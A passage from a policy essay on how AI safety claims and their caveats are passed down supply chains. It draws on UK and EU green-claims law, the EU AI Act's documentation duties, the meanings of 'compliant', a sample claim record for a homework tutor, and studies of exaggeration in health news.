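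Suppose a test using teenagers' questions would show that a developer's chatbot gives unsafe advice in 3% of long conversations. If the developer ran the test and then advertised the chatbot as safe for teenagers, it would be in serious legal trouble. Publishing the 3% figure would remove much of the case for deception but would give plaintiffs evidence for a negligence claim. Hiding it would invite charges of concealment like those Oregon and Virginia have brought. The developer might therefore prefer never to run the test, since it can't conceal a defect it hasn't found. Florida's "should have known" standard weakens that incentive, because a company can be liable for a defect it failed to look for.

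OpenAI has so far continued to disclose safety problems despite the risk of liability. Three months after Florida quoted OpenAI's old admissions, the company published the GPT-6 Astra card, which disclosed that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. That is a short time, however, and SB 53 requires large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, so the card may be weak evidence of what OpenAI would disclose voluntarily. No such requirement covers most of what the states are suing over, including advice to teenagers.

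Developers seem more likely to make vaguer safety claims than to stop making them, because they still want to advertise. "Refused 98% of dangerous requests in our March test" can be proved wrong, while "built with safety in mind" probably can't. A developer that replaces the first claim with the second lowers its legal risk but leaves product makers with nothing they can check. Florida has challenged vague claims too, and if a court agrees that they can mislead, they will offer developers less protection.

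Where a developer puts a warning also affects both arguments. OpenAI disclosed GPT-4's failings in a technical report, but Florida says its advertisements mentioned no errors. The disclosure therefore helped Florida show what OpenAI knew, but it did not help the people who saw the advertisements. If OpenAI had put the same warning in the advertisements, it would have been part of the company's defence.

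## What green-claims law says about claims passed down a supply chain

Sellers of tents, trainers and soap often advertise environmental benefits based on evidence held by another company. Regulators have dealt with such claims for decades, and the FTC issued its first guides to environmental marketing in 1992. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's main consumer protection authority, has since addressed the supply chain directly in *Making green claims* (2026), which it published in January after businesses asked who is responsible for a claim when someone else has the information needed to verify it.

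### Making a claim by stocking a product

Under UK consumer law, a business can make an environmental claim through words, pictures or logos, or by leaving out something a buyer needs to know. It can also repeat someone else's claim, and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) considers that a shop may do so just by stocking a product. If a manufacturer prints a false claim on a label, the manufacturer and the shop may both be liable, even if the shop never mentions the claim in its advertising.

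The CMA accepts that retailers can struggle to get evidence from their suppliers. It advises retailers that can't get this evidence to consider wording the claim in a way they can verify. For example, a shop with a certificate for a jacket's lining but not its outer fabric could advertise only the lining as recycled. If the company that first made the claim can't or won't verify it, the retailer may need to reconsider buying the product from that company.

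### No defence of innocence

In a UK civil case, it is no defence that a retailer believed the claim, or that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. CMG's explanation that it had relied on a vendor's materials would therefore fail there too. A shopper who pays extra for a false benefit loses the same amount whether or not the shop was honest. Some breaches are also criminal offences, but the CMA generally prefers to use its civil powers. Since April 2025 it has been able to rule that a business broke consumer law, order compensation and impose a fine without going to court.

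Diligence still affects whom the CMA pursues and how much they pay. When deciding whom to pursue, the CMA considers who made the claim, how much consumers would benefit from action and how likely that action is to succeed. It takes a more serious view of businesses that have no process for checking claims or ignore the one they have. It is also stricter if earlier guidance or rulings, even in another sector, should have made the rules clear. A business that genuinely tried to comply, or corrected the claim before an investigation began, may get a smaller fine. The CMA's guidance covers only how it uses its powers and doesn't bind other enforcers.

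### Tents, trainers and body wash

The CMA illustrates its approach with fictional cases, in which it assumes a breach and considers whom it would pursue.

A camping retailer makes its own tents. One of its fabric suppliers delivers a batch described as "greener as it is recycled", but provides no certificate. The retailer then advertises all its tents as "made from recycled polyester", although some contain no recycled material and none contains more than 50%. The claim now covers the whole range instead of one batch. It is also stronger, since shoppers will probably assume that the fabric is entirely recycled. The CMA would be more likely to act against the retailer than the supplier, because the retailer made the advertising claim and had no policy, staff training or checks. The retailer can also correct the claim most easily, since it owns the factories and can find out what went into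 each tent. But the supplier's "greener" was careless, and the CMA advises suppliers to avoid casual claims that others may take for verifiable ones.

In the second case, a sports brand's product descriptions load automatically onto an online retailer's website, and the brand forbids retailers to edit them. One title reads "100% recycled trainers", but only the sole is recycled, so a claim that is true of one part is applied to the whole shoe. The retailer already does much of what the CMA recommends. It makes random checks, asks for evidence behind a selection of claims, and has the brand declare every year that its claims are accurate. It learns of the mistake from a customer who found the correct information inside the box. The brand refuses to change the title, and the retailer keeps selling the trainers because it feels it needs the brand to compete.

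The CMA might pursue the brand first, because one correction by the brand would reach the customers of every retailer it supplies. The retailer is also responsible, and arguably more culpable after the complaint, because by then it knew the title was false. The information in the box was accurate but came too late to help anyone choose, like a limit that appears only in a system card.

The third case involves a branded body wash with one certified organic ingredient, which makes up 10% of the contents. A supermarket adds it to an "environmental" range and promises that every product in the range is at least 60% organic. This is a change of degree, which the supermarket caused without altering the label. The supermarket is best placed to correct it, by removing the body wash or moving it to a range for products with recycled packaging, which it has. The brand shares some responsibility because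 the supermarket had told it about the range, though not the details, and the CMA expects brands to check how retailers market their products. An online marketplace could inflate a claim in the same way by listing an ordinary chatbot under "safe for children".

### When the product changes and the label does not

A claim can also lose its supporting evidence over time. In another of the CMA's cases, a supplier sells a bed frame labelled as "sustainably sourced" timber and a cheaper one made of unverified timber. When sustainable timber runs short for a year, the supplier makes both frames from unverified timber, keeps the label and the higher price, and doesn't tell the retailers. The CMA thinks the evidence would probably be strongest against the supplier, which could also compensate buyers from all the shops. But it might also examine the retailers' checks, because it expects them to confirm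 regularly that claims are still correct. A product maker that leaves an old safety score on its website after the developer replaces the model creates a similar problem.

In the CMA's last case, a dishcloth's label says "compostable" but doesn't say that customers must return the cloth to certain large stores for specialist processing. The CMA wants this condition on the label itself, because customers shouldn't have to follow a link for information they need to understand a claim. The list of stores can go behind a QR code. By the same standard, a link to a system card would not be enough to qualify the word "safe" on a product page.

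### The EU's bans on green claims

EU law now bans several kinds of green claim in all circumstances, so authorities don't have to judge case by case whether making them is unfair. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024) required member states to apply the bans from 27 September 2026. Segal (2026) reported the next day, in *New EU Anti-Greenwashing Rules Enter into Force*, that they had taken effect.

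The first ban covers generic claims such as "eco-friendly", "green" or "biodegradable", unless the seller can show recognised excellent environmental performance. That means meeting the standard of the EU Ecolabel or an officially recognised national equivalent, or reaching the top level under another EU law, such as class A for energy efficiency. The performance must also be relevant to the whole claim. A class A rating can support "energy efficient" but not "sustainable", which also covers social matters.

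A seller can avoid the ban by stating clearly and prominently, on the same package or web page, what the claim means. The European Parliament and Council contrast the generic claim "climate-friendly packaging" with a statement that all the energy used to produce the packaging comes from renewable sources. The specific statement can still break other rules if it is false, but a regulator knows what to check.

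Another rule bans making a claim about a whole product or business when it applies to only one aspect, such as calling a product "made with recycled material" when only the packaging is recycled. The product title in the CMA's fictional trainers example would probably break this rule.

The Directive also bans sustainability labels unless a public authority established them or they are based on a certification scheme. The scheme must publish its terms, be open to all traders who meet them, and be able to withdraw the label. A third party independent of both the trader and the scheme's owner must monitor compliance.

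The definition of these labels includes marks about social characteristics, and the Directive's examples include human rights and equal treatment. A "bias-free AI" badge on a consumer product might therefore need independent certification even though it has nothing to do with the environment. A "safe AI" badge fits the definition less well.

One of the Directive's rules on software could apply to AI products more directly. Sellers may not withhold from consumers that an update will harm how a device works or the use of a digital service. The European Parliament and Council generally expect the business that develops the update to know this, while other sellers can depend on reliable information from the developer or an authority. They are stricter about features that shorten a product's life. A seller can't advertise a product once reliable information about such a feature is available to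 it, even if it neglected to read that information. If lawmakers applied that stricter rule to AI safety, a product maker could not defend itself by saying it hadn't read the model card.

The Directive does not protect business customers. It applies only to business-to-consumer practices, as the European Outdoor Group, a trade body, notes in its summary of the Commission's questions and answers. *Directive to empower consumers for the green transition has been adopted* (2024), by the law firm Bird & Bird, says the Directive still has some relevance between businesses, presumably because retailers will want labels they can lawfully display.

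### The separate Green Claims Directive

The European Commission proposed a second law, the Green Claims Directive, in March 2023. According to the European Parliament's *Substantiating and communicating green claims*, the directive would have required scientific evidence for explicit environmental claims and limited each claim to the aspects the seller had assessed. An accredited independent body would have checked claims before publication, though the Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted a simpler procedure for some claims.

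Parliament and the Council began negotiating the text in January 2025, but in June the Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal. According to Just Drinks' *EU green claims on halt as Commission withdraws proposal*, the Commission objected that the version under discussion would burden about 30 million microenterprises, or 96% of EU companies. The proposal was still on the Commission's list of pending laws that October.

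The EU's proposed Green Claims Directive is not in force and is listed for withdrawal. The European Commission's *Commission work programme 2027* (2026), published on 4 November, proposes withdrawing initiatives that lack sufficient support. The Austrian chamber of commerce, WKÖ (2026), names the directive among them, and the country's retail association, HV (2026), calls the withdrawal planned.

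WKÖ welcomed the decision, arguing that the checks would have been slow and expensive and would have led companies to drop claims or products. Gros (2026), by contrast, writes in *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing* that companies are no longer allowed to make unfounded claims but have no clear way to prove true ones. This is less of a problem for generic claims, which a seller can support with an ecolabel. The new bans give no common method for measuring specific claims such as "40% less water".

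### The American Green Guides

The FTC's Green Guides are advisory, but the agency can take action against green claims that deceive consumers. The Guides advise sellers not to make unqualified general claims such as "eco-friendly", because consumers may read into them benefits that the seller can't prove. They recommend naming the specific benefit clearly and prominently. The Guides also warn that technically true comparisons can mislead. If a rug's recycled content rises from 2% to 3%, "50% more recycled content" suggests a much bigger improvement. An AI company that advertises "half as many errors" could similarly mislead buyers if the rate fell only from 0.2% to 0.1%.

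A seal that doesn't indicate what it certifies counts as a general claim, and a seller who displays one still needs evidence. Citeline's *FTC Final Revised “Green Guides” Tackle Certification Disclosures* reports that sellers should also disclose material connections with the certifier. An AI company that helps fund the body behind its safety seal would be wise to disclose that funding.

The FTC last updated the Guides in 2012. It usually reviews them every ten years, according to PolitiFact's *Red light on greenwashing*, and in December 2022 it asked for comments on a revision. Among other things, it asked how consumers understand unqualified claims about recycled content (Crowell & Moring, *FTC Seeks Public Comments on the Green Guides*). Mon and Rogers wrote in *What's Next for the Green Guides* (March 2025) that no new version had come out, and none appears to have followed.

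### How common misleading green claims were

Over half of green claims in the EU are vague, misleading or unfounded, according to *New EU greenwashing law makes sustainable shopping easier*, a press release from the European Environmental Bureau, a network of environmental groups. The release also says that almost half of the EU's 230 ecolabels have very weak verification or none, and it links to European Commission pages for its figures. The first figure doesn't show how many claims were false, because a vague claim may be true.

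There seems to be no good evidence on whether enforcement has reduced misleading green claims, and the EU's bans had applied for only about ten weeks by early December 2026. The share of claims that are misleading would also be a poor measure of success, so a useful survey would have to count both misleading and accurate claims. Suppose 50 of 100 green claims are misleading, and after a ban sellers delete 30 of these and, out of caution, 30 of the accurate ones. Half of the remaining 40 claims are still misleading, so the share hasn't changed, although consumers now see 60% fewer of each kind.

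### How far the parallel with AI goes

Some of this law already applies to AI products. The UK rules on unfair commercial practices cover digital content as well as goods and services, so the CMA could apply its reasoning about repeated claims to a shop that stocks a talking bear labelled "child-safe". The EU's bans on generic and whole-product claims apply only to environmental claims, but its general rules already cover sellers who mislead consumers about a product's risks or test results.

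Most of the banned practices have close equivalents in AI advertising.

| Practice the EU bans | Green example | Similar claim about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Generic claim without recognised excellence | "Eco-friendly" | "Safe AI" |
| Claim about the whole product based on one aspect | "Made with recycled material", true only of the packaging | "Our assistant refuses 98% of dangerous requests", from a test of the model alone |
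| Label without independent certification | A green leaf the seller designed | A "trusted AI" shield the seller designed |
| Legal duty presented as a special feature | "Free of" a chemical that the law forbids in all such products | "Complies with privacy law" |

The equivalence is weakest in the first row because AI safety has no official grade comparable to the energy rating for washing machines, which sellers can call "energy efficient" if they reach class A. A similar ban for AI would in effect forbid sellers from using the word "safe" unless they explained it on the same page.

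Recycled content is also easier to calculate. If a fully recycled sole makes up 30% of a trainer's weight and the rest is new material, the trainer is 30% recycled. Safety results for separate components can't be combined so simply. For example, a model might give a harmful answer to 2% of dangerous requests, and a content filter might miss 10% of harmful answers in its own test. If the filter also misses 10% of this model's harmful answers, 0.2% of the requests will produce a harmful answer that reaches the user. But this model may phrase its harmful answers in a way the filter never catches, in which case the figure is 2%. Estimating the actual rate requires testing the model and filter together.

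A shop also doesn't change the sole of a trainer it sells, whereas a product maker changes how a model behaves by adding instructions and tools. Correcting a claim at its source, as the CMA prefers, therefore works for a false statement about the model, which the developer can withdraw for everyone, but not for a false statement about the garden assistant's dilutions.

The supplier of the bed frames knew that it had changed the wood and what this meant for the label, but a model developer that releases a new version doesn't know whether the garden assistant will make more mistakes with it. The EU's rule against withholding the harmful effects of an update may therefore do little about effects that nobody has looked for. An annual declaration like the sports brand's would also last too long. OpenAI's cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 came out at most 75 days apart, so a declaration about a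 model should name the version it covers.

In one respect, AI claims are easier to check than green ones. Recycled polyester looks much like new polyester, so a camping shop has to rely on certificates from companies further up the chain. But the firm that sells the garden assistant can ask it about forty weedkillers and compare its answers with the labels on the bottles.

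## The EU AI Act: what must be passed on and what "compliant" can mean

The firm that sells the garden assistant can check its answers against the labels on weedkiller bottles, but it can't easily find out which weaknesses the model's developer knows about. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since August 2024, requires developers to pass on some of that knowledge. The Act has also given sellers a new claim for their websites, "EU AI Act compliant", which can describe several very different legal positions.

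The Act regulates models and products separately. A developer is the "provider" of a general-purpose model, one that can do a wide range of tasks, and a product maker is the provider of an AI system. An organisation that uses the system in its work is a "deployer". Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI changed some duties and postponed others. They took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

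### What developers must tell product makers

The main duty, in the European Commission's *Article 53*, is for a developer to prepare information for businesses that intend to build its model into their products, and to keep it up to date. The information must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own obligations under the Act. It must contain at least the items in the Future of Life Institute's *Annex XII*, a copy of the official list. These include the model's intended tasks, the kinds of product it can go into, the acceptable use policy, the licence and the technical means of connecting it. The developer must also describe the type and origin of the training and testing data, but the list doesn't include test results.

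National authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can get more information than companies that build on a model. Article 53 requires developers to document how they tested a model and what they found, and to give them this documentation on request. For the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", the Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI* specifies detailed evaluation results and a description of any adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave. An official could therefore see a poor test result that a toymaker using the same model would not see unless the developer published it in a system card.

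A product maker could argue that it needs a model's test results to have a good understanding of the model's limitations. This is a reasonable reading of the Act, because its list of what developers must pass on is only a minimum. The developer could reply that a written description of the weaknesses is enough, or that the results are trade secrets, which Article 53 protects. The disagreement matters most for weaknesses that are hard to describe without a number, such as how much more often the safeguards fail after fifty replies than after one.

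Developers of open-source models don't have to prepare either set of documents if they publish the model's weights (its internal numbers) and information about its architecture and use. This exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. Lawmakers presumably considered the documents less necessary for open models because anyone can run and test them. But a small toymaker that downloads one has no right under Article 53 to be told about the problems the developer found.

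### The documentation form

In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code for developers, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Its transparency chapter includes the *Model Documentation Form* for recording the required information, with tick boxes that show who receives each item.

| Item on the form | Product makers | Authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Model name, versions covered and any models it derives from | Yes | On request |
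| Acceptable use policy | Yes | On request |
| Intended uses, or restricted uses | Yes | On request |
| Kinds of product the model suits, or does not suit | Yes | On request |
| How the developer cleaned and filtered the data | Yes | On request |
| Subjects, regions and languages in the data | No | On request |
| Steps taken to find unsuitable sources and bias in the data | No | On request |
| What the developer trained the model to optimise for | No | On request |
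| Results of safety or accuracy tests | No field | No field |

The Code covers evaluations of systemic-risk models in a separate chapter on safety and security, so the last row doesn't mean that authorities can't get them.

Product makers learn about a model's limits mainly from the acceptable use policy and the two fields on uses and products. In both fields, the developer can describe either what the model is for or what it is not for. A developer can therefore complete the field on uses by entering "summarising documents, translation and customer support". A firm planning a recruitment tool can't tell from this answer whether the developer found the model unsuitable for recruitment or never considered it.

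The row on subjects and languages would have mattered to someone in Workado's position, because the main limit of the students' detector was that they had trained it on research abstracts. The detector was too specialised to count as a general-purpose model, but even for models that do count, providers using the form give that kind of information only to authorities.

Product makers can ask developers for more information. A developer that has signed the Code must normally answer within 14 days if the product maker needs the information to comply with the Act and to understand the model's limits relevant to its product. This is probably the Code's most useful provision for a careful firm, which could ask how the model performed in long conversations or in Polish. It doesn't help firms that don't ask, and developers can still withhold trade secrets.

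The product maker may not pass the information on. Article 53 makes it subject to confidentiality rules, so a cautious firm might hesitate to repeat even a caveat to its customers. The Open Data Institute, which campaigns for openness about data, points out that signatories don't have to publish their documentation; the Code only encourages them to consider doing so. The Code does require them to keep old versions for ten years after a model's release, which could help an investigator establish what a product maker knew when it wrote a claim.

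### When a supplier must disclose known failures

The Act places stricter duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or assesses credit (European Commission, *AI Act*). Under *Article 25*, the maker of such a product must have a written agreement with each supplier of a model, tool or component. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and help that the product maker needs to comply fully with the Act.

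The Omnibus added the words "AI model" to this provision, so model developers are now clearly among the suppliers. But the parties still negotiate the details, and a small firm may have to accept whatever a large developer offers. The AI Office can publish voluntary template terms for these contracts. Suppliers of open-source tools are exempt from the written agreement, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. It is unclear how a firm that only downloads a model would reach an agreement with a developer that is unaware of the firm.

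Article 25 also makes a business the new provider of a high-risk system if the business puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. For example, an employer that adapts a general office chatbot to rank job applicants takes on the provider's duties, and the chatbot's original maker has to cooperate. Since the Omnibus, this cooperation has explicitly included disclosing "known limitations and failure modes" and, where relevant, giving access for testing.

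This is the Act's most explicit duty to pass on caveats, but the chatbot's maker can avoid it by clearly specifying that nobody may turn the system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use may be enough to remove the duty to explain what goes wrong. An employer that read the terms would still have a clear warning.

It is still unclear how much a business must change before the change counts as a substantial modification. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (June 2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reports that the AI Office was preparing guidelines on this and on responsibilities along the chain. The question will come up often, because a product maker may replace its model several times a year.

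For high-risk systems, the Act also requires the product maker to state the system's accuracy and known limits in its instructions to deployers. Business customers must therefore receive test results for the finished product, which are more useful to them than the model's scores.

### Which rules apply in December 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. This also postponed the duties in Article 25.

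| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model developers | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| Transparency duties, such as telling people they are dealing with a chatbot | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or of children | 2 December 2026 |
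| High-risk systems in listed areas, including recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

A developer that ignores Article 53 can therefore already be fined, but a supplier that hides its chatbot's failures from an employer does not yet break Article 25.

### What "compliant" can refer to

By "compliant", a seller may mean only that the model's developer signed the Code. Signing commits the developer to following certain procedures, but the Code states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". A company can also comply without signing if it shows the Commission that it meets its duties in another way.

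"Compliant" can also mean that the developer meets the duties for a particular general-purpose model. Under Article 53, it must have prepared the two sets of documents, adopted a copyright policy and published a summary of its training data. None of these duties requires a minimum score on a safety test. Developers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate their models and reduce risks, but meeting these duties doesn't amount to approval for any particular use either.

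The most demanding status is that of a high-risk system that has passed a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight. The product maker then adds the CE mark found on many products sold in the EU. In many cases nobody outside the company checks the system, whereas even a SOC 2 report involves an outside accountant. According to the Omnibus, outside assessors currently have a role in only one of the listed areas, biometrics, so the maker of a recruitment tool assesses its own product.

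The European Commission's *Article 48* gives buyers a way to tell whether an outside body took part in the assessment. If one did, its identification number must follow the CE mark and appear in any advertising that says the system meets the requirements for the mark.

Finally, the product may have only light duties under the Act, or none. The garden assistant mainly has to make clear to shoppers that they are talking to a machine. Its maker could do that and truthfully call the assistant "EU AI Act compliant" without having checked any of the dilutions it recommends.

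A talking bear may also fall into this group. The Omnibus clarifies that AI is not a safety component just because it is inside a regulated product, but it is one if its failure would endanger health and safety. Someone could argue this about the robot that suggested jumping from a roof. The toy would be high-risk only if product law also required an outside assessment of it. The Commission's guidelines on classification were still in draft in July, according to Paul, Weiss (2026). Toys sold in the EU already carry a CE mark under toy-safety law, and a parent could easily mistake it for approval of the chatbot.

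Some high-risk products will also be lawful without ever meeting the high-risk requirements. If a company sells the first unit of a system before the rules apply, it can keep selling the same design with no additional obligations. A recruitment tool launched in 2026 could therefore still be on sale in 2029 without a conformity assessment. A significant change to the design ends this exemption, and replacing the model might count as one.

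### A recruitment tool on a compliant model

Suppose a firm sells employers a tool that scores CVs from 0 to 100. The developer of the underlying model has signed the Code and meets all its general-purpose duties. It has also tested whether the model gives men and women different career advice, and found no difference.

The firm instructs the model to favour "steady careers", and employers shortlist everyone who scores above 70. The firm then tests the tool on 1,000 invented applicants with equal qualifications, half of whom took two years off to care for a child.

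| Applicants | Number | Shortlisted |
|---|---|---|
| No career break | 500 | 300, or 60% |
| Two-year break for childcare | 500 | 180, or 36% |

Since mothers take most such breaks, the tool could put women at a serious disadvantage. The developer's test was sound, but it didn't include the firm's instruction or the cut-off of 70. Neither the completed form nor the signature on the Code could have revealed the problem. As the provider of a high-risk system, the firm will have to find and correct such faults itself, unless the grace period covers the tool.

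The firm's own compliance wouldn't automatically extend to later products either. If it passed a conformity assessment and then changed the tool substantially, it would need to assess the new version. A staffing agency that sold the tool under its own name would legally become the provider, although a contract could divide the duties differently. An employer that used the tool would still have duties as a deployer.

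In December 2026 the firm might choose among several claims.

| Claim | What it tells an employer about the tool |
|---|---|
| "Our model's developer has signed the EU Code of Practice" | Nothing, even if true |
| "Built on an EU AI Act compliant model" | Nothing, though many readers would apply it to the tool |
| "EU AI Act ready" | Little, unless the firm lists what it has done |
| "EU AI Act compliant" | That it meets the rules now in force, which do not yet include those for recruitment tools |
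| "Certified under the EU AI Act" | Something false, since no outside body has certified it |

The second claim presents the model's status as if it were the tool's. The fourth may be literally true, but an employer would probably think the firm had already met the high-risk requirements.

### A presumption that the Code does not give

Companies that advise others on compliance can also inflate a legal status. In May 2026 RiskTemplate (2026), a commercial compliance site, wrote that the Code "creates a presumption of compliance". Under such a presumption, authorities would have to treat a signatory as compliant unless they could show otherwise. The Omnibus states that codes of practice do not have this effect.

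Only harmonised standards, which are technical standards the EU has officially recognised, give a company a presumption of compliance. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. One harmonised standard for AI providers, on quality management, came out that month. A company that follows it is presumed to comply in its management procedures, but not in its product's accuracy.

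RiskTemplate's mistake is understandable, because the Commission presents the Code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards. The RiskTemplate page correctly warns product makers that they are not exempt just because a large developer supplies their model. But a product maker that believed the page's sentence about a presumption could wrongly tell its customers that EU law presumes its model to be compliant.

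### Which law covers a false claim

The AI Act has no general ban on falsely advertising a product as compliant, so most such claims are left to other laws. For consumer products, the main one is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. It prohibits misleading statements that are likely to affect a consumer's decision. It also bans some practices in all circumstances, including falsely claiming to have signed a code of conduct or that a public body has approved a product. Labelling a consumer chatbot "Approved by the EU AI Office" would therefore be unlawful if the office had never approved it.

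The EU bans companies from presenting a legal duty as a special feature of their product, and the ban isn't limited to environmental claims. A company that advertised "AI Act compliant" as its consumer chatbot's advantage over rivals might break the ban even if the claim were true, since the rivals have to comply as well.

The recruitment firm sells to employers, so these consumer rules don't protect its customers. The EU's 2006 directive on misleading and comparative advertising does cover claims to businesses, but it has no similar list of banned practices. Under both the 2005 and 2006 directives, courts or authorities can require a seller to produce evidence for its factual claims. The firm would then have to show what it meant by "compliant" and how it had checked.

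A false CE mark falls under separate rules. Article 48 applies the general principles of a 2008 EU regulation. Under that regulation, a manufacturer that uses the mark takes responsibility for the product's conformity. The regulation also prohibits other signs that could mislead people about the mark's meaning or form, which might include a home-made "AI Act" badge that resembles the CE mark. Member states must act against improper use and set penalties.

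### Who enforces the Act

The Commission, through its AI Office, supervises general-purpose models and can fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. National authorities supervise most products. The agenda for a September meeting of the European AI Board, where member states coordinate their work, included enforcement priorities and recent incidents. Brinsa (2026), in *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*, infers from this agenda that regulators are already handling cases, but it is weak evidence of that.

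This division affects who can compare a product's advertising with the model's test results. If a developer makes its own recruitment tool, the AI Office generally supervises both the tool and the model, and can request the documents for each. If an independent firm makes the tool, a national authority supervises it and must request the model's documentation through the AI Office. The Code limits such requests to what is "strictly necessary" for the authority's supervision.

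## Disclosure rules that would keep a claim within its evidence

A product maker that receives the EU's documentation form still has to work out what it may claim on its own website. A claim record, a short document attached to one assurance, could settle this in advance. Every business that repeats the assurance would pass the record on unchanged. No law requires the format below, but most of its parts have precedents in other industries.

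### A claim record for a homework tutor

Suppose a developer sells access to a language model called Larch 4.1. Its staff write 200 harmful requests in English and send each to the model as a single message. The model refuses 198 of them, or 99%. Another company wants to use the model in a homework tutor for pupils aged 11 to 16 and sell the tutor to schools. The developer could give that company this record.

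| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact wording | "Larch 4.1 refused 198 of 200 harmful requests in its developer's single-message English test, May 2026." |
| Object and version | Larch 4.1 on the developer's own service, with the standard content filter on |
| Test and result | 200 requests for help with weapons, drugs, fraud or self-harm; 198 refused, 2 answered |
| Conditions | English, one message at a time, no product maker's instructions, no web access |
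| Exclusions | Longer conversations, other languages, children's wording, correctness of answers, harmless requests refused by mistake |
| Who tested | The developer's staff, who also graded the replies; no outside check |
| Expiry | 31 May 2027, or earlier if the developer changes the model or the filter |
| A downstream business may say | The exact wording, with a link to this record |
| A downstream business may not say | That the result applies to its product, or that the developer has tested or approved the product |

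The wording gives "198 of 200" because a percentage alone doesn't show the size of the test. Two failures in 200 are compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 3.6%. The exclusion of harmless requests also matters, because a model that refused every message would score 100% but would not help a pupil writing an essay about the Holocaust.

No developer can list everything its test left out, so any condition missing from the record should count as untested. If pupils can send the tutor photographs of their worksheets, the company can't assume that the 99% figure covers photographs just because they aren't listed as an exclusion.

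The record expires on a fixed date or when the model changes, whichever comes first. If it expired only on a fixed date, it could outlast a model that the developer replaces after ten weeks. The date is needed because a claim about an unchanged model could otherwise stay up for years while people found new ways around the model's safeguards.

### Which claims the tutor company may make

| Claim on the tutor's website | Permitted? | New evidence needed |
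|---|---|---|
| "Runs on Larch 4.1" | Yes, while true | None |
| The record's exact wording, plus "The developer has not tested this tutor" | Yes, until expiry | None |
| "Our tutor refuses 99% of harmful requests" | No | The same kind of test on the complete tutor |
| "Keeps to its limits for a whole homework session" | No | Long conversations in the words pupils use |
| "Just as safe in Spanish" | No | Tests in both languages, large enough to compare |
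| "Gives correct answers in maths" | No | Marked answers to a sample of maths questions |
| "Safe for children" | No | No single test would do; the company should make narrower claims |

To test the claim about whole sessions, the company could run 300 conversations of thirty messages each. If none contained a harmful reply, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such conversations would. Testing the claim about Spanish would take more than 200 requests in each language, because with only 200, even two failures in English and eight in Spanish could be due to chance.

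Each new test would need its own record because the company would be testing the tutor rather than Larch 4.1. It would give these records to schools, and a school that mentioned the tutor's safety in a letter to parents would have to keep to the records' wording.

### Do caveats survive repetition?

Researchers have closely studied the loss of caveats in health news, where a claim passes from a scientific paper to a press release and then to a newspaper. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the original papers and 668 news stories. It counted a statement as exaggerated if it went further than the paper.

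| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases with it | News stories with it, if the press release had it | News stories with it, if the press release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause claimed from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about people from animals, cells or simulations | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Many claims therefore already went beyond the evidence before journalists repeated them. The study by Sumner and colleagues is observational, and some findings may simply be tempting for both press officers and journalists to overstate. Sumner and colleagues place most of the responsibility on the scientists, who normally approve the press releases. If AI claims spread in the same way, correcting a developer's launch announcement would do more good than correcting any one product maker's website.

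Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, tested two kinds of edit in a randomised trial of 312 press releases from nine press offices. One edit matched the wording of the main claims to the evidence, and the other added a statement about whether the study could show cause and effect. They suggested the first edit for one group of releases, the second for another, both for a third, and only a trivial synonym change for a control group. The press offices could reject any suggestion. The researchers then analysed 2,257 news stories without knowing which group each belonged to.

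The randomised comparison found only small effects. A statement about cause and effect appeared in 15% of news stories when the researchers had suggested one and in 10% when they had not, a difference that could be due to chance. Headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time with suggested wording and 52% without, a statistically significant difference. The trial could not detect much more, because press offices rejected many suggestions and often wrote cautiously without being asked.

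Adams and colleagues also compared press releases by their final content, regardless of the random groups. When a release included a statement about cause and effect, usually a caveat, 20% of the news stories had one too, compared with under 1% when it did not. Releases with caveats may have differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence of an effect, but journalists evidently almost never added such a caveat themselves. If two successive businesses in an AI supply chain each kept caveats at the same 20% rate, only 4% of caveats would reach the buyer.

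News stories kept caution more often when it was part of the press release's main claim. For observational studies, 64% of news stories made a suitably cautious main claim if the press release did, compared with 34% if it did not. These figures aren't strictly comparable with the 20%, since many journalists were cautious without prompting, but they are a reason to put "single-message English test" inside the claim instead of in a note below it.

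Caution did not measurably reduce news coverage in either study. In the trial, 55% of press releases attracted news coverage whether or not the researchers had suggested more careful claims. This is only mildly reassuring for the tutor company, because a school choosing between two tutors may still prefer the one marketed with stronger claims.

Publicity about exaggeration may also have helped reduce it. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that the share of press releases overstating a correlation fell from 28% in 2014 to 13% in 2015, after the first study appeared. But the margins of error overlap, and the fall may have had other causes.

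### What happens to licence terms in AI supply chains

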